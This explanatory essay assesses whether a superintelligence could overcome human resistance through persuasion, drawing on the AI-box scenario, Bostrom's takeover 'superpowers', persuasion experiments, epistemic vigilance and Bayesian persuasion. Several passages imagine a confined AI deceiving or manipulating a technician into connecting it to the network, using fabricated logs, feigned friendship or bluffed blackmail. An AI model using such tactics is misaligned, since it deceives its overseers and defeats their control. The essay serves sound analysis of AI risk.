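# Can greater intelligence alone overcome human resistance? The bottleneck argument about superintelligent persuasion

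## What is in dispute

Superpersuasion is persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans. Some researchers and technology executives expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI far cleverer than any person, to have this ability and to be able to talk people into almost anything. Sceptics doubt this because people also have to be listening and have some reason to trust what they hear. On this view, often called the bottleneck argument, extra intelligence adds little where attention and trust are missing.

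Take a superintelligence on an isolated computer. It has no robot body, no bank account and no internet connection, and all it can do is put text on one screen. In front of the screen sits a technician whose employer forbids one thing: plugging in the network cable. The technician agrees with the rule, wants to keep the job and is free to get up and leave. The AI wants the cable in. Is being cleverer enough? (In a role-play called the AI-box experiment, human players acted out a version of this scene.)

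The screen is the AI's channel. A channel is any route by which a persuader reaches people, so a social media feed, a phone line or a human helper who passes on messages would also count. Resistance is everything that stops the persuader from persuading someone: walking away, distrusting the machine, thinking of a counter-argument, forgetting the conversation, or asking a colleague who thinks the idea is bad. The case is harder for the AI than real life because it has only one user, while commercial chatbots have hundreds of millions. But it is also easier, because that user's job is to read the screen, so the AI gets more attention than most persuaders do.

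### What counts as talking someone into it

Suppose the cable goes in. Whether the AI talked the technician into it depends on how it got its way.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat persuasion as one form of influence, alongside coercion and exploitation. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. It can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative persuasion exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent physical threat. Exploitation, which they leave aside,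 means taking unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. They do not define trade, which ordinarily means giving people something they want in return for what they do.

The AI might show the technician temperature logs indicating that the cooling system will fail within the hour and that only a call for help over the network can prevent a fire. This is rational persuasion if the logs are genuine, and plugging in the cable may even be the right decision, but it is deception if the AI invented them. A technician who cannot check the logs cannot tell which it is. Manipulation does not require falsehood either. An AI might notice that the technician is lonely on the night shift and be good company for three weeks before asking for a small favour, all without saying anything untrue.

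Coercion and trade depend on something outside the conversation. A threat to publish the technician's medical records has force only if the AI holds the records and can publish them, and a £10,000 bribe requires the AI to have £10,000. An AI that succeeds this way has shown that it has leverage or money, not that it is skilled with words. A remark in *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the most effective persuasion is to bribe or blackmail the target, and then calls it trivial that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion. That does look easy if persuasion includes bribery and blackmail, but the argument gives little reason to expect it if they are excluded.

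The line between persuasion and coercion or bribery is not sharp, though. The isolated AI could bluff about the medical records, or promise to pay once it is free, and it would then be relying on words again. The researcher Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, deals with this by excluding only "unskilled" coercion and financial inducement, such as a robot pointing a gun at you. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest as well as yours and show them true evidence of it. An AI could be superhumanly good at spotting such bargains, so it would be at least as persuasive as honest persuasion allows. This seems right, but that minimum may be low when the persuader wants something that is bad for the listener.

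Writers also disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses manipulation as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and considers whether all such influence is manipulation. A practical argument for counting manipulation as persuasion is that people or AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix manipulation with rational persuasion, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out, and that selective use of true facts is hard to classify as either. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames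 the client's body in the same session.

The broad sense also suits the dispute better, since an AI trying to get the cable plugged in has no reason to use only sound arguments. So persuasion here means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force or payment. Manipulation means influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement, and when it works through communication, it is a form of persuasion.

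### Intelligence and power

The word "cleverer" also needs defining. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent that is intelligent in this sense is good at finding means to its ends, but it may lack the power to achieve them. A prisoner may work out which key opens the cell and still not have it, or there may be no such key. A superintelligence would presumably find the best available message for the technician, but that message might still not work.

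Looser definitions of intelligence obscure this gap. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three notions of intelligence in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014): the ability to perform human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity of general cognitive effectiveness, and the means-ends skill of the earlier paper. If "effectiveness" includes getting one's way with people, a superintelligence overcomes human resistance by definition.

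In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) disputed Bostrom's inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size brought humans a spectacular gain in power, but Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans brought no such gain. A superintelligence might therefore have the kind of power over people that a man has over a mouse, or only the kind that an elephant has over a mouse. Davis also complained that in Bostrom's scenarios the AI gets a whole set of abilities, including psychological manipulation, "just by virtue of its superintelligence".

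The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom does not claim that an AI would be omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over humans. MIRI adds that machines might one day think a million times faster than brains do, a far bigger gap than the one between elephant and mouse. But it concedes that if a scientific breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may limit the AI more than its speed of thought does. Much of the argument over persuasion is about whether the need for human attention and trust limits an AI in the same way, or whether an intelligent enough AI could do without them or get them quickly.

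### Three readings of superpersuasion

Bostrom's 2014 book made persuasion part of the theory of AI takeover. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would let the AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wants. An AI that lacked this skill but was good at AI research could build it. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, which for persuasion include those of all the world's advertisers, diplomats and preachers.

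In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, possibly with "very strange outcomes" (post reproduced in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). If he is right, superhuman persuasion takes less than superintelligence, and it is a separate question how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman described a different worry, in which the whole world talks to one model that subtly convinces people of something without intending to. That danger comes mostly from the model's reach and hardly at all from brilliant argument. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in a professor's experience people are "pretty hard to persuade".

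None of this settles how strong "superhuman" persuasion is supposed to be, and people use the phrase for at least three different claims.

The most modest claim is that an AI persuades better, on average, than the best human would. By this standard, an AI that shifts the typical listener only slightly is superhuman if the best human persuader would shift that listener even less. Linch's standard is similar but somewhat higher. It requires an AI to be "meaningfully better" than the best humans on several important dimensions, such as being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Linch says explicitly that this does not require "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack human thinking the way a software exploit hijacks a program.

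A stronger claim is that an AI could persuade some people to do extreme things, such as give up their savings or commit a crime. Elon Musk made a claim of this kind in October 2026 when he predicted, in a remark Tadepalli also quotes, that many people will "get one-shotted" (gaming slang for being defeated by a single blow) by super-persuasive superintelligences. Human cult leaders and fraudsters already persuade a few people to do such things, so the disagreement is about how many would fall for an AI and whether the AI could find them. The AI's task also depends on whether it can choose its target, since winning over one particular technician is much harder than talking to ten thousand technicians when only one has to comply.

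The strongest claim is that an AI could get anyone to do anything, so whoever is sitting there would plug in the cable. OpenAI once included something close to this in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the old "Critical" threshold for persuasion: content strong enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that goes against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harms, which Mowshowitz thought was a poor reason. Taken literally, the strongest claim also conflicts somewhat with El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of persuasion, which excludes influence that nobody could resist even in theory.

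Critics have often attacked the strongest claim, as Davis did with "virtual omnipotence", while writers who worry about AI persuasion often defend a much weaker one. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small edge may be enough for an AI company that already reaches almost a billion people through its chat windows. Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, grants an evolutionary argument that there should be no easy way for an untrusted party to manipulate a human, but she is still worried. The two sides can easily end up arguing about different claims. A proof that mind control is impossible would not refute the argument about a small edge, and a study in which an AI beats champion debaters tells us little about whether an AI could persuade the technician who has decided not to plug in the cable.

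Some recent sceptics address the modest claim directly. Tadepalli accepts that AIs persuade better than expert humans in studies but denies that this carries over to ordinary life, where nobody has agreed to listen. Simon grants that AI systems persuade but doubts that this ability easily turns into real-world influence. These objections are better than the one about omnipotence, and experiments can test them.

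### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the experiments ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), participants rated one of ten positions on UK policy this way, then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned persuader, either an AI or a human.

In an invented example, a thousand people rate their agreement with a new tax, and the average is 50. Researchers randomly assign half of them to chat with an AI that argues for the tax and the other half, the control group, to chat with it about gardening. Afterwards the first group averages 62 and the control group 52. The control group's two-point rise shows what would have happened anyway, perhaps because of that day's news, so the effect of the AI's arguments is 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points (pp). This is a change in average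 agreement, not the share of people who changed sides, and it doesn't show how the change was distributed. Everyone may have shifted by 10 points, or one person in five by 50 points and the rest not at all. Only the second result would suggest that the AI can change some people's views by a large amount.

Other studies use other scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's answer and the group's average. If it is 25 points in the tax experiment, the 10-point effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 SD, which researchers can compare with a result from a study that uses a seven-point scale.

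Outside the laboratory, a campaign might text the 500 people in the AI group an invitation to chat and get only 50 replies. The conversation moves those 50 people by 10 points, as before, but not the other 450. The average effect over all 500 is 50 × 10 ÷ 500 = 1 pp. This is the intent-to-treat effect, which averages over everyone the researchers assigned to the treatment, including those it never reached. The AI argues as well as it did in the laboratory, but the average effect is nine-tenths smaller because most people did not reply.

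## The bottleneck argument, premise by premise

Sceptics usually defend one or two steps of the bottleneck argument and leave the rest unstated. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To influence people, a persuader must reach them, hold their attention, have enough of their trust, move them when it makes contact (the effect per contact) and leave a change that persists.
2. These factors combine roughly as a product.
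3. Greater intelligence mainly raises the effect per contact.
4. The effect per contact has a ceiling.
5. So greater intelligence alone yields only limited influence.

Premise 2 can be written as a formula:

lasting changes ≈ N × r × a × t × e × p

N is the number of people the persuader wants to influence. The persuader reaches a share r of them, and a share a of those reached pay attention. Of the people paying attention, a share t trust the source enough to consider the message. The message persuades a share e of them, and a share p of those persuaded stay persuaded.

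Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign wants to influence 1,000,000 people. Only 2% engage with it (reach and attention together), it moves 10% of those (trust and effect together), and 15% of the changes last. That produces 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 300 lasting changes. A perfect persuader with the same 2% engagement would move everyone who engages and get 3,000. A persuader no better than the original campaign, but with 40% engagement, would get 6,000.

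The figure of 3,000 is generous, because it assumes that a perfect persuader also overcomes all distrust. If 60% of the people who engage distrust the source too much for any message to move them, the perfect persuader gets only 1,200. The 15% is less arbitrary than the other numbers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after their conversations, and the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about 15% of its original size. (That is a share of the average shift, though, and not a share of the people who shifted.)

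Multiplying the factors does not by itself create a bottleneck, because doubling any of them doubles the result. The campaign gets 600 whether it moves 20% of its listeners instead of 10% or engages 4% of the public instead of 2%. But some factors have more room to grow than others. No share can exceed 100%, so engagement could rise fiftyfold, the share moved only tenfold, and persistence less than sevenfold. Access is the bottleneck here because engagement, at 2%, is the smallest share. If 80% of people engaged and the campaign moved 1% of them, skill would be the bottleneck.

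So the argument depends on the actual numbers. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), Ben Tappin objects that most studies measure how much a message moves the people who see it and neglect how many people see it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Tappin co-wrote, cites this work for the point that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure. A post that is three times as persuasive as another will still have less influence if the other has a thousand times as many viewers. This finding is good evidence about the content that people and companies have produced so far, but it can't show how persuasive a superintelligence's content would be.

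### Messages must be received and accepted

The product model is older than the dispute about AI. In the late 1960s the psychologist William McGuire described persuasion as a chain of steps: a person has to encounter a message, attend to it, understand it, yield to it, remember it and act on it. The chance of getting to the end is the product of the chances at each step. With six steps and a 50% chance at each, fewer than 2% of people get there. McGuire often reduced the chain to two parts:

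P(change) = P(reception) × P(yielding, given reception)

The political scientist John Zaller developed a similar model of public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people receive some political messages, accept some of those, and answer a pollster's question from whatever accepted ideas come to mind at that moment. A message has no effect on a person who never receives it or who rejects it.

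Both models explain why the people who follow a subject most closely are often not the easiest to persuade. Their knowledge makes them more likely to receive a message but also helps them resist it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people who ignore politics receive 10% of a campaign's messages and accept 80% of those, so 8% of the messages succeed. Experts receive 90% but accept only 10% of those, because they know the counter-arguments, so 9% succeed. People in the middle receive half and accept half of those, so 25% succeed.

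This supports the idea that influence is a product, but it also shows that raising one factor can lower another, because a more attentive audience may also be more critical.

### Reach and attention

Premise 1 is that a persuader needs all five factors. Most of the evidence for it concerns reach and attention and comes from research on false political information.

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier address the fear that generative AI would flood the internet with convincing falsehoods. They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume far more than supply does. Misinformation is already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small group of very active users seek it out and consume most of it. More posts would compete for the same finite attention, and more convincing posts would have little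 effect because most people would never see them. Misinformation is so rare compared with reliable content that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. For personalised messages, they write that the cost of reaching people, rather than of creating the content, "remains a bottleneck".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached the same view in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023), writing that the bottleneck "has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". They checked this against the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which covers every case in WIRED magazine's database of political AI use. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made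 similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They add that a false political message mostly succeeds with people who already agree with the message, and those people don't need a sophisticated fake.

That is a fair test of whether AI gave propagandists something they could not already buy, but a poor test of a persuader that talks to each voter separately. Both groups of sceptics allowed for such a persuader. In *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag* (2023), written after Meta's language model LLaMA leaked, Narayanan and Kapoor called personalised conversation "probably the biggest threat" from language models in disinformation and fraud. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention in a footnote that AI might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as entirely speculative at the time. It is less speculative now that hundreds of millions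 of people talk to chatbots every week. The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy its users' attention, although users who come for something else, such as a recipe, may not be receptive to political arguments.

A different objection is that the formula counts how many people are persuaded, while some goals require persuading only one. The technician in front of the isolated computer is already reading the screen, so reach and attention are close to 100%. Persistence hardly matters, since the technician only has to stay persuaded until the cable is plugged in. That leaves trust and effect per contact, which the argument from scarce attention doesn't address.

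Even in a large population, the persuader may need very few successes. If one in 10,000 people who engage would do something extreme, then two of the 20,000 who engage in the invented campaign would. Two people would rarely be enough to decide an election, but they might be enough if they were employees with the right passwords. Fraudsters already work this way. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a paper arguing that spammers deliberately make their messages *less* persuasive so that only the most vulnerable people reply. Spammers accept a lower effect per contact because their difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the whole scam.

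### Do the factors multiply?

Premise 2, the product, is true almost by definition. If each share is a share of the people who completed the previous step, multiplying the shares gives the share who reach the end. The formula makes a substantive claim only when used to predict what happens if a persuader changes one factor and the others stay the same.

The other rates may change when engagement rises. The invented example raised engagement from 2% to 40% and assumed that the persuader would still move 10% of listeners. But the first 2% presumably engaged because the subject interested them, and the people who join later may be harder to move. Suppose the persuader moves 10% of the original 20,000 but only 4% of the additional 380,000. That is 2,000 + 15,200 = 17,200 people, of whom 15%, or 2,580, stay changed. This is fewer than the 3,000 that the perfect persuader got with 2% engagement.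 So the comparison that makes the bottleneck argument look so strong can reverse if a larger audience is less receptive.

The effect of reach also depends on trust. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change and ways to limit it. Repetition increased support for climate measures among people who viewed scientific authority favourably, but those who viewed it unfavourably found the repeated messages more tiring to read and became less supportive. More reach can therefore leave a distrusted persuader worse off than no reach, which the formula can't represent because a share can't be negative.

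Other interactions help the persuader. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* notes that some psychological research finds mere exposure to a claim makes it more believable, so reach may raise the effect per contact. People also pay more attention to sources they trust, and each person who changes their mind may pass the message on, extending the persuader's reach.

The formula also leaves out rival persuaders. The same review raises the possibility that AI-written messages on both sides of an issue would cancel out. Every factor could then be high for each side without overall opinion changing. This supports the sceptic's case about elections, where both parties can use AI, but not about a private conversation in which nobody argues the other side.

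### What intelligence improves

According to premise 3, intelligence makes a persuader better at persuading the people it talks to but does little for the other factors.

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a general reason to accept this. Intelligence helps an agent gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and not facing discrimination. An AI may have few of these, and Grace knows of no reason to think that a lead in intelligence would eventually outweigh them. Among humans, intelligence doesn't seem to dominate the other factors. By Grace's rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than the people who elect them.

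One objection is that humans are too similar in intelligence for the comparison to show much. Grace answers with chess, where the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. The gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is wide compared with what lies below it. Grace may be right about chess, but a modest pay premium within the human range is weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

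In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, much as Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from power. They attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence. An AI could therefore be the most capable persuader ever built and still have no power over anyone if nobody had connected it to anything.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't rule out turning capability into power, and this matters most for persuasion. A brilliant persuader can ask for an internet connection, which a brilliant chess program can't obtain by playing chess. Most of the resources on Grace's list, such as allies, standing and trust, come from other people. Grace concedes this in a sketch of a future in which AIs own nothing, cannot vote and face general suspicion. They are still very persuasive and nobody can stop them from communicating, so there is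 "a constant risk of people willingly handing ...".

Premise 3 is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. If 98% of its audience wasn't listening, an agent with that skill would see that engagement was the smallest factor and work on that, rather than spend all its effort on better wording. It might fail, because it could identify the bottleneck and still be unable to remove it. But defending the premise requires a reason why the agent would fail, and the formula doesn't provide one.

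Some sources suggest practical ways an AI might raise the other factors. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* lists cheap and rapid output, constant feedback from clicks and replies, and long-running conversations that let a system learn about each user. It adds that people who use AI as an assistant, colleague or romantic partner may come to trust and defer to it. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* argues that changes in how malicious content spreads are a growing concern, as well as the content itself. This conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI left distribution unchanged.

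Several of these advantages, however, owe little to intelligence. A simple program can send a million messages, and a person can come to trust a chatbot because it is always available. Even the effect per contact may depend more on speed than on intelligence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over specially coached champion debaters vanished when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. So an AI could overcome the bottlenecks without refuting the claim that intelligence *alone* cannot. That would be little comfort, since a superintelligence would presumably have the speed and the copies too.

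### Is there a ceiling?

Premise 4 is trivially true in one sense, since nobody can persuade more than 100% of listeners. A persuader who already persuades 10% can improve at most tenfold. The more interesting claim is that the real limit is well below 100%, because some people will not do some things whatever anyone tells them.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, illustrated this in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk on the website Idle Words, by imagining Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking is far more intelligent than the cat and can study its behaviour for as long as he likes, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, he can't talk it into going. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was severely disabled, because a new AI would also have no usable body and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. A stronger man, such as Einstein, could pick the cat up, but he would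 be using strength instead of intelligence. Hawking fails because no message would persuade the cat, even though it is in the room with him.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) objects that humans, unlike cats, cooperate and routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a persuader can do far more with speech or text. MIRI adds that someone with enough time could train the cat by rewarding it step by step. Treats are arguably payment, but the point about time stands. The reply seems a good answer to the analogy, because the AI and the technician share a language and Hawking and the cat do not. It shows that persuasion can achieve more with humans than with cats, but not that it can achieve a great deal.

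Grace discusses the same question more generally as one of "headroom", the room for improvement above human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because a good human player already plays perfectly. Weather forecasting may have little, because the weather is too chaotic for even a very intelligent forecaster to predict much further ahead. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but also describes a possible world with little of it, in which AI could not predict or manipulate people much better than humans already do, and better advertisements would soon meet better defences.

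Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful outputs, also offers a case for a high ceiling, since it has produced programs that play Go better than their makers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* suggests that the same method could discover arguments that persuade people in ways the system's operators don't understand. But a Go program can play against itself and use the rules to determine who won, whereas a persuasive message can only really be tested on people. Training on other AI models' judgements is cheaper, and the review cites a study in which those judgements correlated fairly well with human ones. A system trained only this way might still learn what AI models rate as persuasive instead of what persuades people.

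The ceiling also depends on what the persuader asks for. A persuader might get nearly every listener to agree that a charity does good work, but almost none to give it their house. A single value for the effect per contact hides this difference, so evidence of a high ceiling for changes of opinion that ask little of the listener doesn't show that the ceiling is also high for acts that require a large sacrifice.

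### How limited is "limited"?

The conclusion says that intelligence alone yields limited influence, and sceptics mean different things by this.

Much of the research supports only the claim that intelligence is not what limits persuaders today. Simon, Altay and Mercier defend roughly this claim for misinformation, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Simon and Altay later repeated in *Generative AI and elections* that current concerns are overblown "in light of the available evidence". The claim is plausible for mass persuasion, but it may not stay true. If engagement in the invented campaign rose from 2% to 80%, further engagement could increase the total by at most a quarter, while better persuasion could still multiply it by ten. Skill would then be the bottleneck, even though human psychology had not changed.

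One can also safely claim that any fixed channel has a ceiling, however intelligent the persuader. Even if intelligence raised trust, effect and persistence to 100%, a campaign that engages 20,000 people could not directly change more than 20,000 minds, compared with 3,000 in the original example, where persistence stayed at 15%. But the ceiling may be too high to reassure anyone. A chatbot with a billion users could persuade up to a billion people, and the isolated computer only needs to persuade its one technician.

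The strongest version is that no amount of intelligence could get a persuader the channels it lacks. The cat example suggests this, and a sceptic needs something like this claim to conclude that a superintelligence would stay weak. It requires a much stricter premise 3, on which intelligence raises the effect per contact but doesn't increase access, even indirectly. MIRI replies that an internet connection is enough, because an AI could use it to open an email account, telephone people or hire freelancers. But hiring takes money, and an isolated AI has no connection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adds that platforms control access through identity checks and will probably tighten them as AI grows more powerful. These are real obstacles, but people run the checks and can grant exceptions. The premises don't establish whether an AI could persuade them to.

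## Why listeners resist, and whether a cleverer speaker gets past it

Whether an AI could talk somebody into opening a channel depends on how people decide what to believe when the speaker wants something from them. Psychologists have studied the checks people make. Economists have worked out how far a persuader could move a listener who never makes a mistake, and their answer doesn't depend on how clever the persuader is.

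### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. They reason that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in listeners, and a falsehood sometimes does that better. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. People still listen, so they must be judging what to trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average.

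Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable informant has to be competent and mean well. An art dealer may know a lot about Japanese prints and still be a poor guide to one they are selling. Children make such judgements early. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. Other checks concern the content, such as whether a claim fits what the listener already believes.

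Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people move confidently among strangers while paying some attention to where everyone is going.

People seem to check a claim more carefully when it matters to them. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then learned whether each was true. When distracted at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people believe first and check later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. Later experiments used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

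This helps the technician at the isolated computer, who has every reason to care whether the AI's story is true. But people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. They also rely on general impressions of trustworthiness, which they form within a tenth of a second of seeing a face. An AI on a screen has no face to misread, but it could be accurate and helpful for weeks, and that record would count in its favour when the technician judged whether to trust it.

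The evolutionary argument also has a gap. It implies that trust benefits listeners *on average*, among the speakers they usually meet. A few exceptional speakers could still deceive nearly everyone, and human ancestors never encountered a superintelligence.

### Hard to fool when it matters

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, makes the fullest case that people are not gullible. He argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. His evidence ranges from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns.

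One difficulty for this view is that many people hold absurd beliefs. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child abuse ring connected to Democratic politicians. One believer went there with a rifle to investigate. Almost all the others did nothing of the kind, which would be strange if they were as sure of the story as they would be of a fire next door. Believing it had few consequences for them, so they had little reason to check. On this account, the spread of wild rumours is weak evidence about whether a persuader could get people to act against their own interests.

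*Book Review*, an essay on the website Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are discriminating listeners but doubts that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful. People lose their savings to fraudsters, and it is hard to say they had nothing at stake. Groups can also weaken their members' vigilance. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community of believers who shut out dissenters and made it difficult even for a neutral observer to interview them. Mercier, in *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, treats failures of this kind as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. That may be right, but a persuader who can find those bugs could exploit them even if people are not gullible in general.

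Mercier also calls the mechanisms "open vigilance", because they let people change their minds when they get the right evidence. This matters for AI, which can tailor its message and answer questions, while most mass persuasion can't. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence was too weak and generic. They had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which tailored its evidence to each person, and belief fell by about 20%. So vigilance protects people from bad arguments more than from good ones, and leaves them exposed to bad arguments that they can't tell from good ones.

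### Refusing to follow a good argument

Listeners who can't tell the difference can also defend themselves by ignoring arguments altogether. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes this defence in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He thinks it would be a terrible idea for more people to accept a conclusion whenever someone gives them a valid argument for it. If someone brings him a good argument that mainstream historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will say that it makes complete sense and still refuse to change his mind.

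Alexander's justification is that when false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that its conclusion is true. Suppose 10 out of 100 surprising claims are true, and an ordinary clever speaker can find a convincing argument for 9 of the true claims and 27 of the 90 false ones. A listener who hears a convincing argument should then raise the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 9 ÷ 36 = 25%. A superintelligence might be able to argue convincingly for all 100 claims, in which case hearing its argument should leave the probability at 10%.

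So the cleverer a rational listener knows a speaker to be, the less weight they should give its arguments. Intelligence could even make a speaker less persuasive if listeners know about it.

But this defence also blocks true arguments. A technician who ignores every warning from the AI will ignore the warning about a real fire. The defence also requires a certain temperament. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people largely kept their convictions even after repeated arguments from an AI, but that some participants were more easily moved. These participants trusted language models more and scored higher on "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys thinking hard. This is only a correlation, but it fits Alexander's worry that taking arguments seriously can get a person talked into things.

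### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how much a persuader can get from a perfectly rational listener, one who updates beliefs on evidence using Bayes' rule. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially believe this probability is 0.3.

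The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the results honestly, whatever they are. With no evidence, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always discovers the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. But the prosecutor can win more convictions with a less accurate investigation.

In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The best investigation for the prosecutor returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones (a 3 in 7 chance for each). It returns "innocent" for the other 40. When the judge sees "guilty", the probability of guilt is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

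No investigation can do better than this. A rational listener's beliefs after the evidence must average out to the belief before it, because evidence that could only ever push belief upwards would already have been taken into account. Here the judge ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If the judge convicted 70% of the time, with a belief of at least 0.5 each time, the average would be at least 0.35, which is too high. When the starting belief is below the threshold, the general rule for a yes-or-no decision like this one is

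highest possible success rate = starting belief ÷ belief needed to act

which here is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who has to report results honestly does at least as well as one in any other communication game with the same listener. So 60% is a ceiling, and a superintelligent prosecutor couldn't beat it.

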